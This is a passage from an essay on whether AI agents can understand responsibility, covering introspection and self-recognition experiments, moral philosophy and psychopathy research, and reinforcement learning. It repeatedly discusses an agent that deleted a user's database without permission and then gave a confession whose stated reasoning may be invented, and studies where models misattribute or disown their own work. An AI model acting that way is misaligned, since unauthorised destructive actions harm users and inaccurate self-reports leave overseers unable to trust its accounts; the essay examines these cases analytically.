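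The human comparator's prediction starts from a copy of a command that exists only when the person acts, which gives it another way to recognise the person's own actions. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token in the same way whether it is about to write that token or read someone else's. When the model writes, a separate sampling step picks the token, usually with some randomness, and the model receives it as input without any record of how it was picked.

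A plan would be a closer equivalent of the motor command. Given an open-ended prompt, the post-trained models had largely settled on a topic before writing the first word, but the pretrained models had not. When the researchers started a post-trained model's answer on a different topic, the model's uncertainty rose.

The results for Olmo 3 suggest that a model can learn to recognise its actions as its own without being trained on its own attempts. Olmo 3 first preferred its own text after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, but only when the text was labelled as the assistant's. After preference training, it also preferred its own text without that label. Neither stage trains a model on what it is currently writing. Reinforcement learning with checked outcomes then made the preference stronger, so practice at acting may strengthen the effect, even though the effect appeared without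 it.

Models can also answer when asked whether they wrote an earlier response. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that these answers depend on a different mechanism from the change in uncertainty, one that operates only immediately before the answer. A model may therefore process its own text differently from other text and still be wrong about which text it wrote. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that some models were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed, and that Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. Crane's agent was asked why it had deleted the database, which was an easier question because answering it did not require the agent to work out whether it had done so.

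### Inserted words and inserted thoughts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) tested whether a model consults its earlier internal activity when it claims or disowns an answer. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced the answer with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models typically replied that it was an accident.

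Lindsey repeated the exchange, but added a pattern of activity that represents "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence. The models then disowned the word less often. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that it had intended the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the inserted answer did not have a similar effect. So the models seem to check an answer against their earlier activity, which is roughly what a comparator does.

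This may still not amount to remembering an intention. The added pattern could have made "bread" seem a natural response to the sentence, and the model might then have accepted the word because it was the sort of thing it would say. Lindsey confirmed that the models could still copy out the sentence, so the pattern had not simply overwritten what they read. He also allows that a model may be recalculating a likely answer, consulting a stored plan, or doing something in between. In any of these cases, a model can claim a word it never produced and give a motive for saying it.

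In his best-known experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its internal activity and asked whether it noticed one. For each of 50 words, he found the pattern to inject by recording the model's activity when it was about to discuss that word and subtracting the average for other words. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and identified the word on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one.

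Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the word, because a model that had already written "bread" several times could work out the answer from its own text. He also checked whether the injections just made the model say yes, and found that they did not increase the rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions. But the ability depended heavily on knowing about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to recognise the injected thought in 2 of 50 trials.

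### What the models are detecting

Other researchers have since found that models from outside Anthropic can detect injections too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model played its trained assistant role, and the researchers attribute the ability largely to post-training. Consistent with this, Lindsey's pretrained models had done badly because they often claimed to notice injections that had not happened.

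The results vary considerably with the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when the prompt included a document about how models can introspect. A similar document raised accuracy in the smaller model that the study mainly examined.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected word. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". When they guessed incorrectly, the report of a problem was accurate but the word was made up. The PocketOS confession could similarly combine an accurate admission that something had gone wrong with an invented account of the guess behind it.

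Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even accurate detection may not be self-knowledge. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activity" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject, but did not intervene on its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, yet they often classified these trials as injections. Even when offered "the text manipulated me" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

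This failure matters for responsibility because an agent that confuses an instruction with an internal disturbance can't be trusted to say whether it acted on orders. The PocketOS agent could check the log for an order, but many influences on a model are less obvious than a logged order. However, Singh and colleagues tested only open models, since nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the original ones, and they don't claim that models lack introspection altogether.

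Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard, which requires a representation that is about another representation. A programmer could add a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity gets too large. The rule might be accurate, but nothing in the system would represent its own state as altered. They think that finding such a representation will take evidence of how the network is organised as well as correct answers. By this standard, the human comparator might not count as self-knowledge either, because it may be little more than an alarm for large mismatches. Such an alarm would still be useful to an agent that needs to know whether it did something.

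### Predicting and explaining one's own behaviour

The confession also gave a reason for the deletion, and testing reasons requires a different method. In an early attempt, *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own responses in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second did, which suggests that it used information about itself that the second had not learned from those facts. But it succeeded only on simple tasks, and it may have simulated its response rather than observed its own states.

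Researchers could test the confession with a similar comparison, by giving the log to an unrelated model and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If that explanation was just as good, the confession would not be evidence of special access. The confession could still be correct, just as an accident investigator who wasn't in the car can often explain a crash.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan accept a weaker standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. They deny that a model was introspecting when it described how it had written a poem, with details that resembled a human poet's account of drafting. They do count as introspection a case in which a model correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how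 random its choices are, from its own writing. Lindsey would exclude this case because a reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the text. Most of the PocketOS confession is like the temperature example, but its claim about a guess may be closer to the poem example.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues looked for beliefs that guide a model's answers and tested whether the model could report them (*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, they told a model that a supposedly reliable source had stated that the capital of France was New York, then asked it what the capital was. While the model reasoned, they measured how often they could decode "Paris" or "New York" from its internal activity. The model usually gave the answer that they could decode more often. Strengthening the rejected answer inside the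 model shifted its final preference toward that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence that something like a belief influences what the model does, if a decodable answer counts as a belief.

The evidence that models can report these beliefs is weaker. After 30 examples, the models had to classify the strength of each belief as low, middling or high. On factual questions they were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that did at least as well using only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later processing. Perhaps models hold firmer beliefs about famous places, and anyone can judge a place's fame from its name.

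Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they altered the internal activity of the model Gemma without changing the question, the share of "high" reports for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%. Singh and colleagues reply that the alteration may only have disturbed a calculation about the names. The experiment shows that the reports depend on internal activity, as all of a model's outputs must, but it does not show that the model was monitoring its beliefs.

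### How well people explain themselves

People often fail to recognise what influenced their own choices. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one they thought best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with the same everyday theories that an observer would use. Such an explanation may be right, but the person can't judge that any better than the observer can.

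People can defend choices they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only about 13% of these trials. Some praised features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have. This is called choice blindness, and Claude's defence of "bread" is similar to it.

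An invented explanation therefore doesn't show that a model lacks something every competent person has. But these experiments involve quick choices with little at stake. Someone who spends an hour deciding whether to delete a database will usually remember some of that hour, including the options they rejected. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their own plans and what they were attending to. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to find out whether the agent considered the live data before it sent the command, and whether its later account changes if it didn't. With access to the model, they can rerun the choice and examine the model's internal activity, which they can't do with a shopper.

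### What "I" refers to

Even in an accurate confession, "I" must refer to someone. A person normally has the same body when they act and when they later apologise. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models have nothing comparable to settle what "I" refers to. The underlying model keeps no record between calls unless the software supplies one, and several agents can run on the same model at once. Perrier and Bennett think that an agent must remain identifiable over time before anyone can attribute plans or reasoning to it.

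If "I" refers to the weights, then "nobody asked me to delete anything" is a claim about every conversation Opus 4.6 was having that afternoon, and some other user may well have asked for a deletion.

"I" might instead refer to the assistant, the character that post-training teaches the model to play. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the view that a language model is a simulator that can produce many characters and identifies with none of them. The confession would then resemble that of a narrator in a novel, although the deletion here was real. Their results suggest that post-training sets the assistant apart from the other characters. Llama 3.1 70B was more certain when it both wrote and read a text as the assistant than when it did both as a pirate or a scientist. This makes the assistant the model's most practised role, but it doesn't settle whether the model and the character are one agent.

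The confession fits best if "I" refers to the particular session, meaning the model together with its tools, instructions and log. This session received the rules and sent the command, so on this reading "I deleted the database" is true, even if the same model is helping someone with their homework elsewhere. But a session doesn't last. A promise to be more careful would bind something that might no longer exist by the evening, unless the software carried a record of the promise into later sessions.

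A person can forget an action and still correctly use "I" to refer to whoever did it. A woman who reads in her old diary that she once crashed a car can truthfully say "I did that" without remembering the crash. But she can't recover from the diary any thoughts she had as she took the bend and didn't write down.

A person who was present for an action has an advantage in explaining it over someone who reads the record later, but a language model's advantage comes from having the same weights and the whole text. Suppose Crane had closed the session and given the complete log to a fresh copy of the same model. Apart from rounding differences, the copy would calculate the same internal activity from the same text, so it could explain the deletion as well as the original could. If the software had instead replaced the log with a summary, even the original session would have lost access to that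 activity.

The model also relies on the log to identify which actions were the agent's. If someone had sent the deletion command by hand and recorded it as the agent's, the agent would have had little evidence to judge by except how well the command fitted its earlier activity. Lindsey's models disowned "bread" on that basis, but a deletion that looked like a natural next step in fixing a login problem would be much harder to disown.

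## Feeling, caring and the understanding of responsibility

A person who deletes a colleague's work by mistake usually feels bad about it, and the colleague may stay angry even after the files are back. The PocketOS agent confessed in the language of self-reproach, but nothing shows that it felt any. Whether this matters depends on whether feelings are part of understanding responsibility or only accompany it.

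### Resentment, guilt and gratitude

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the classic argument for the importance of feeling to responsibility in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If a man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives the victim a reason to resent him. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, guilt and similar feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference people show in their actions. On his view, holding someone responsible is largely a matter of being prone to these attitudes towards them.

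This helps explain why excuses work in two ways. "He slipped" removes the grounds for resentment on one occasion, because the man showed no ill will. "He's only three" is a reason to supervise and teach the child rather than resent him at all. Strawson called this stance toward the child the objective attitude.

A system without feelings could never take any other stance, and someone might argue from this that it cannot understand responsibility:

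1. Holding people responsible consists largely in having reactive attitudes towards them.
2. Nobody can understand a practice like this without being able to take part in it.
3. A system without feelings cannot have reactive attitudes.
4. Therefore such a system cannot understand holding people responsible.

Strawson's argument supports the first premise but not the second. Someone who has never been jealous can still learn what makes people jealous, when jealousy is groundless and how it can end marriages. Resentment seems no harder to learn about, and models' partial agreement with human judgments of blame suggests that they have learned many of the conditions that make resentment appropriate. They might still have no sense of why another person's ill will should bother anyone.

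### Judgements in inverted commas

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare described a way of using moral words without that sense. Someone who says "You ought to visit your aunt" may mean only that people expect such visits. Hare called this an inverted-commas use of "ought", because the speaker reports other people's standard without adopting it. He thought a sincere moral judgement, by contrast, commits the speaker to acting on it when the occasion arises.

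Pretraining seems ideal for teaching a model to make inverted-commas judgements, because it rewards the model for knowing what people call wrong. The wording of an answer can't show whether the model also makes moral judgements of its own. A person who only reported common opinion would have no reason to say "Everyone accepts this, but it's wrong", but a model could write that sentence because reformers have often written it.

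Hare's own test, how an agent acts, is not conclusive either. An agent that calls unauthorised deletion wrong and then deletes a database without permission fails the test, but so do people who break promises they sincerely believe they should keep. Passing the test also proves little. A doorman may enforce a dress code every night while thinking it ridiculous, and post-training could likewise make a model follow a rule without giving it any view about the rule's merits.

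### Whether understanding pain requires having felt it

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent must be sentient, which means at least being able to feel pleasure and pain. She borrows the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise exactly as people do, but without empathy, guilt or any other feeling. Véliz thinks algorithms are partly like this, because they do some of what people do and there is little evidence that they feel anything. Her argument is roughly as follows:

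1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires moral understanding and values.
2. Understanding what it means to inflict pain on someone requires having felt pain.
3. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything. Its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached.
4. Therefore a being that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.

If a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and carries it for her, it does what a considerate person would do, but on Véliz's view her struggle is not a reason for the robot.

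The conclusion is about moral agency, but the second premise is about understanding. No behavioural test could refute that premise, because a zombie by definition behaves just as a person would. People born unable to feel physical pain provide a different kind of evidence, because the premise, taken literally, implies that they don't understand what it means to hurt someone.

In 2006, Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain. The patients judged the pain in other people's faces about as well as a comparison group did. But they gave lower pain ratings than the comparison group when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction. The patients' judgements of pain were closely related to their emotional empathy, which was not the case in the comparison group.

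Brain imaging also suggests that patients who have never felt pain can respond to it in others. According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, the sight of someone in pain activates the insula and cingulate cortex in these patients, as it does in other people. The patients also use additional prefrontal areas, perhaps because they work out what the other person is going through. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* adds that images of bodily damage distress them. The hypnosis study also found that when people who can feel pain had their own pain dulled, their brains responded less to someone else's. The ability to feel pain therefore seems to contribute to this response in people who have it, but people without it can respond in another way.

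Véliz's second premise is therefore too strong if it requires physical pain. She could weaken it to require only some kind of suffering, since the patients have presumably been lonely, frightened or bereaved, and the link with empathy suggests that they draw on such feelings. The weaker premise is much harder to test, because every adult has suffered.

"What it means to inflict pain" is also ambiguous. It may refer to what pain feels like, which perhaps nobody can know without feeling it, or to how pain affects people. For example, they dread it, can't concentrate, and will give up almost anything to make it stop. Many judgements of responsibility rely only on knowing these effects, and people have written a great deal about them.

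### Commitment without feeling

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet bases responsibility on commitment rather than feeling. Keshet argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself, which requires the capacity to take its actions as its own and mental states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer lacks such states, because "22°C" means something only to the people who read it. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend expresses a commitment and can be asked to answer for it, but harm caused during an epileptic seizure expresses no commitment. Keshet argues that language models meet neither requirement and so are not responsible for anything.

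Keshet's argument is about bearing responsibility, and it addresses understanding mainly where he defends his claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. There he relies on older arguments, including Harnad's. A lack of commitments would not by itself show a lack of understanding. A court interpreter translating a confession says "I stabbed him" and understands every word, but she is not confessing to anything. Keshet could reply that she makes commitments of her own outside court and perhaps learned what commitment is by making them, but that would be a separate claim about how people learn and would need its own evidence.

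Keshet also points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one. He says it cannot reconcile the two answers. People also contradict themselves, and researchers could test this claim about models by showing a model both answers, asking it to revise one, and checking whether its later decisions follow the revision.

### What psychopaths say about rules

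A manipulative liar could meet Keshet's conditions without caring about anyone. Studying psychopaths can therefore help test whether moral understanding requires concern for others. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a profound lack of empathy and guilt. Psychologists measure it on a scale, and less than 1% of the general population scores above the usual threshold. If people need empathy and guilt to understand wrongdoing, psychopaths should understand it poorly.

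In 1995, James Blair tested adult psychopaths with the moral/conventional task, which psychologists had developed for children. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) describes the eight stories he used. In the four moral stories, a child hits someone, knocks someone over, smashes the school piano or takes another child's bag. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child leaves the classroom without permission or a child turns his back on the teacher.

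The participants say whether each act is OK, how bad it is from 1 to 10, and why it is bad. They then say whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it. Children as young as three generally think a teacher's permission makes it all right to talk in class but not to hit someone.

The psychopaths in Blair's study did not make this distinction reliably, and they referred less often to the victim's welfare. But they tended to say that none of the acts would be OK, whatever the teacher said, so they did not treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Blair suggested that these prisoners were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that one could equally conclude that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

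Dolan and Fullam gave the stories to 115 male offenders aged 13 to 18. Under the normal rules, those with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional acts as well as the others did. When the teacher allowed the acts, high scorers distinguished between them less than medium scorers did. High scorers also tended to find both kinds of act more permissible than low scorers did, whereas the adults Blair tested had been unusually strict.

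In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones. They did this to remove the incentive to make a good impression by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

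Their method separates how strict a person is from how well they tell the acts apart. Suppose a prisoner privately thinks hitting is much worse than talking in class, but condemns both to impress the parole board. In Blair's version he seems unable to distinguish them, but when he has to choose which of the two is wrong regardless of the rules, he picks hitting.

Other moral tests also show only small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning, so it accounted for about 2.6% and 1% of the variation, respectively. The "unusual" answer to the dilemmas was to sacrifice one person to save several. Many philosophers would give the same answer, so it is poor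 evidence of a failure to understand morality.

### Whether psychopaths believe what they say

Levy objects that the forced-choice study asked prisoners, in effect, what normal people think is wrong. An anthropologist could answer that question about a society whose morality she rejects. To know that hitting is wrong, a person must believe it, and Levy thinks psychopaths may only have learned how others use the word "wrong". He adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, as one might expect if they were working out a pattern. Prisoners with more of the emotional features of psychopathy also did worse.

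Levy thinks psychopaths may fail to understand wrongs that depend on causing distress, but he allows that they may understand other wrongs. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols, whom he discusses, argue that people who can't appreciate suffering as a reason may have other routes to moral knowledge. For example, someone could think hitting is wrong because God forbids it or because it is cowardly.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate people's own standards from their knowledge of society's. The researchers asked some American participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy affects answers to moral dilemmas through both people's own standards and their knowledge of society's. This complicates the view that psychopaths know society's standards as well as anyone but do not share them.

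Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the forced-choice study, has also defended a view close to Levy's. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes experiments on prisoners' automatic reactions to words such as "murder". In prisoners with low psychopathy scores, words for moral wrongs triggered a negative response in less than a second. In those with high scores, this effect was much weaker or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. This distinction matters legally because in many places a defendant can plead insanity if a mental disorder left them unable to appreciate that their act was wrong.

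These reactions are hard to fake, but they may not measure understanding. Sinnott-Armstrong took the method from research on implicit bias, which finds that people who sincerely believe in racial equality can still have biased automatic reactions. Few would say that these people don't understand racial equality. By the same reasoning, a psychopath with no automatic reaction to the word "murder" might not care about murder but still understand why it is wrong.

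Some differences appear only when researchers ask a more specific question. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* tested 102 students with moral dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm one person for a greater benefit, but not more likely to call doing so acceptable. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathy made little difference to judgements about physically harming people but a larger difference to judgements about frightening them. This fits the idea that the deficit mainly concerns other people's distress.

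Judgements about accidents bear more directly on responsibility. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?* describes a study in which offenders with psychopathy judged accidental harm more permissible than other offenders did, possibly because the victim's suffering affected them less. If so, feeling leads other people to judge an accident more harshly when someone is hurt. Kant's view of moral luck conflicts with ordinary judgement about whether they are right to do so, so the leniency of offenders with psychopathy does not show that they misunderstand responsibility.

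### Moral understanding as an ability

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills gives an account of moral understanding that does not require feeling. A person can know from a reliable friend that an act is wrong, but to understand why it is wrong, they must be able to follow someone else's explanation and explain it in their own words. They must also be able to draw the conclusion from the reasons, and identify the reasons when given the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones.

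Suppose it was wrong to delete a student's thesis because she lost a year's work and had not agreed to the deletion. Someone who understands why it was wrong can reach that verdict from the facts and say which facts mattered. They can also see that burning a neighbour's only copies of his family letters is wrong for a similar reason, but that deleting a draft the student wanted to get rid of is not wrong. Compassion may help a person notice what the student has lost, but on Hills's account the understanding consists of these abilities.

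Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, goes further and argues that even a moral agent does not need subjective experience. She thinks that action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding are possible without it. A moral agent does need access consciousness, which means that information is available to its reasoning and memory. For example, a woman's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to pack her passport, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also leave open the possibility that future systems could have a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness, although they deny that current ones are genuine agents.

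If the deletion was wrong because the student lost a year's work, someone who thinks feeling is essential can still ask why her loss matters. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and Véliz could say that they stop at something a person has felt. On Hills's account, it is enough to recognise the loss as a reason and reason correctly from it.

The disagreement is partly about the word "understand". If a psychopath had all the abilities Hills describes but was unmoved by the student's loss, one could say either that he understood the wrong and did not care, or that he did not fully understand it. The first description is clearer because it separates whether someone can explain a wrong from whether it affects what they do, and researchers can test each separately.

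Caring may not require feeling either. Semler discusses a popular view that defines desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, rather than by a feeling. A woman who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel any longing for it. By analogy, a system might care about people's losses in the sense that it reliably avoids causing them, even when nobody has mentioned them and avoiding them makes its task harder. Véliz would deny that this is real valuing, but the system's behavior would still make a great difference to the student.

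### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) describes their method. The model wrote stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and the researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity corresponding to each emotion.

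According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represented similar emotions in similar ways. The main differences between the representations roughly matched how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. The model also represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. When the researchers strengthened particular directions in the model, its preferences changed, and so did how often it behaved in ways its developers did not want. The representations therefore affect what the model does as well as how it writes about emotion.

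*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* suggests that they may really represent situations. People often use emotional language to describe the situations they are in, so a representation of having little time and few options left would overlap with the direction for "desperate". Suppose *s* is the model's full representation of its situation. It can be divided into two parts:

s = s_E + s_⊥,

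where s_E is the part that the 171 emotion directions can express and s_⊥ is everything else. Measuring *s* along any emotion direction *e* gives

e · s = e · s_E,

because e · s_⊥ = 0. The emotion measurements therefore miss everything in s_⊥, however much it affects the model's behaviour. Steering would work on either interpretation, because strengthening "desperate" would also change how the model represents its situation. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the settings used to elicit an emotion may partly confound their results.

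Researchers could compare the two interpretations by looking for situations that have the same emotion measurements but differ in other ways. If the model behaved differently in them, something outside the emotion directions would have to cause the difference.

Even if the directions do represent emotions, the model may not feel them. The directions for the current speaker's emotion overlap with those taken from stories about other people. A novelist writing about a desperate man also needs some representation of desperation, which affects every sentence she gives him, but she needn't be desperate herself. The human brain also responds in overlapping ways to one's own pain and to someone else's, but we have other reasons to believe that people feel pain, while whether a language model feels anything is the question in dispute.

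If a reactive attitude is a state that responds to ill will and changes how one treats the person responsible, these findings make it more plausible that a model could have one. But they concern emotion in general, and nobody has shown that the model forms anything like lasting resentment toward a particular person. Steering experiments also can't detect a reactive attitude if it has to be felt, because they measure only a state's effects. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete emotions.

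### Where the comparison with psychopaths fails

A psychopath is an imperfect comparison for a model that can recite moral rules and feels no guilt, because psychopaths know harm at first hand. They can be injured, they feel pain and frustration, and they have interests of their own, such as money and staying out of prison. A psychopath can therefore learn what harm is from his own case and only has to discover that other people object to it too. Psychopaths show that a person can classify wrongs correctly with very little empathy or guilt, but not that a being could do so if nothing had ever been good or bad for it.

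Levy thinks that even this may not be enough for full understanding. He argues that psychopaths have difficulty imagining their own past and future, and so do not properly grasp what makes a person's life valuable. In his view, this greatly reduces the blame they deserve. Psychopaths do have a past and a future, but it is unclear what would count as either for a language model.

Models may have something like interests of a different kind. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bacterium, which moves towards food and away from danger, apparently without being conscious. Training can likewise give a model goals, such as making a program pass its tests. But a model may be no worse off for failing a test, whereas a bacterium dies if it doesn't find food.

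Psychopaths often know a rule and break it for their own benefit. A model without interests would have no such motive, but it could still harm people because its task did not mention them. Post-training could make a model more considerate than many people, whether or not it felt anything.

The comparison is more useful for designing tests. Blair's prisoners may have condemned everything to please the people who could release them, and a model may condemn everything because post-training rewarded answers that human raters approved of. The forced-choice version, which makes subjects choose between acts, would help with this problem in models as it did in prisoners. It would not answer Levy's objection, though, because pretraining directly teaches models to predict what people call wrong.

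## What tool use, trial and error, and robot bodies add

Pretraining teaches a model what people call wrong. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks it teaches only what people say, on this or any other subject, and not what happens. Newer training methods let a model act and then adjust it based on the results, so they should provide some of what he thinks is missing.

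### Sutton's complaint

In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton grants that language models can predict what a person would say, but adds, "They don't have the ability to predict what will happen." His argument is roughly this:

1. Knowledge of the world is knowledge of which events follow which, and especially of what will follow if one acts.
2. A learner acquires it by predicting, seeing what happens, and changing when the prediction is wrong.
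3. A language model learns from examples of what people said. When it says something itself, the consequences don't correct it.
4. Therefore a language model has no real knowledge of the world.

Patel objects that a model will predict a user's reply if someone asks it to. Sutton answers that the model won't be surprised by a different reply, because the unexpected reply doesn't change it. Sutton is right about the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use a model. But a model can change its approach within a conversation. Patel gives the example of one that abandons its method halfway through a maths problem.

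The third premise also leaves out the reports of other people's experiments in the training text, such as programmers' logs. A network that predicts the computer's responses in a log is predicting the actual results of actions, though someone else took them.

Even if understanding responsibility requires experience of acting, that experience is far from enough. Squirrels act and live with the results all day without acquiring a concept of negligence. Sutton says that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he regards language as a thin veneer on top, but most of what there is to understand about responsibility lies in that layer. Patel points out that seal hunting in the Arctic takes so many steps that each generation has to copy its elders. Rules about who owes what to whom look like the same kind of knowledge.

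Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. They cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. They also distinguish rewards based on an expert's judgment of a system's output from rewards based on what the output leads to. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can bake the cake and report how it tastes. Similarly, a rater might approve of an agent's message that it has tidied a student's folder, while a program that checked the folder would find the thesis missing.

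### How a model learns from using tools

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no harm.

1. The model reads the task and the log so far, and writes a command.
2. The sandbox runs the command, which may change some files, and adds the output to the log.
3. The model reads the output and writes another command, and so on until it stops.
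4. A program checks the result and assigns a reward.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights according to the reward.

In a simple version of the last step, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt contributes

change in weights = η (R − R̄) Σ_t ∇ log p(a_t | h_t),

where *R* is the attempt's reward, *R̄* is the average reward, *a_t* is a token that the model wrote, and *h_t* is everything in the log before it. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more likely, and η sets the size of the change.

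Suppose three attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, and a fourth loses 1 point because the model deletes a file the user needs. The average is 0.5, so each success scores 0.5 above it and the failure scores 1.5 below. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the fourth attempt less likely, including the sensible commands before the deletion, because the reward doesn't identify which command caused the loss. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is similar to the problem of finding an actual cause. Repetition helps because harmless commands also appear in successful attempts, where they are rewarded, so their penalties tend to cancel out.

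This kind of practice can be more informative than ordinary human experience. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so many of the differences between attempts are unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, as Woodward's definition of an intervention requires. The developer can also restore the same files before each attempt. If the sandbox always responds in the same way, two attempts that differ in a single command show what would have happened with the other command. A driver who has crashed can't return to the day before and have the car serviced to find out whether that would have prevented the crash.

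However, training only adjusts the model according to the attempts' scores, without letting it compare the attempts. Many training methods also leave the sandbox's output out of the update, so they train the model to choose commands without directly training it to predict what the commands will do. Sutton treats choosing actions and predicting their results as separate parts of an agent. He says the agent learns what its actions lead to by seeing what happens, and that reward is only a small part of what it learns from. According to the theorems on agents and world models, a model that chooses well over long tasks must have learned a good deal about consequences, but it isn't directly rewarded for that knowledge.

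### What the model keeps

Training by trial and error changes a model's habits but leaves it with no record of how it got them. A model that deleted a thousand files in training may now avoid deleting files without remembering any of the deletions. People are partly like this too, since adults don't remember the falls that taught them to walk. But to answer for a particular act, a person needs a memory of it or evidence about it, which a habit doesn't provide.

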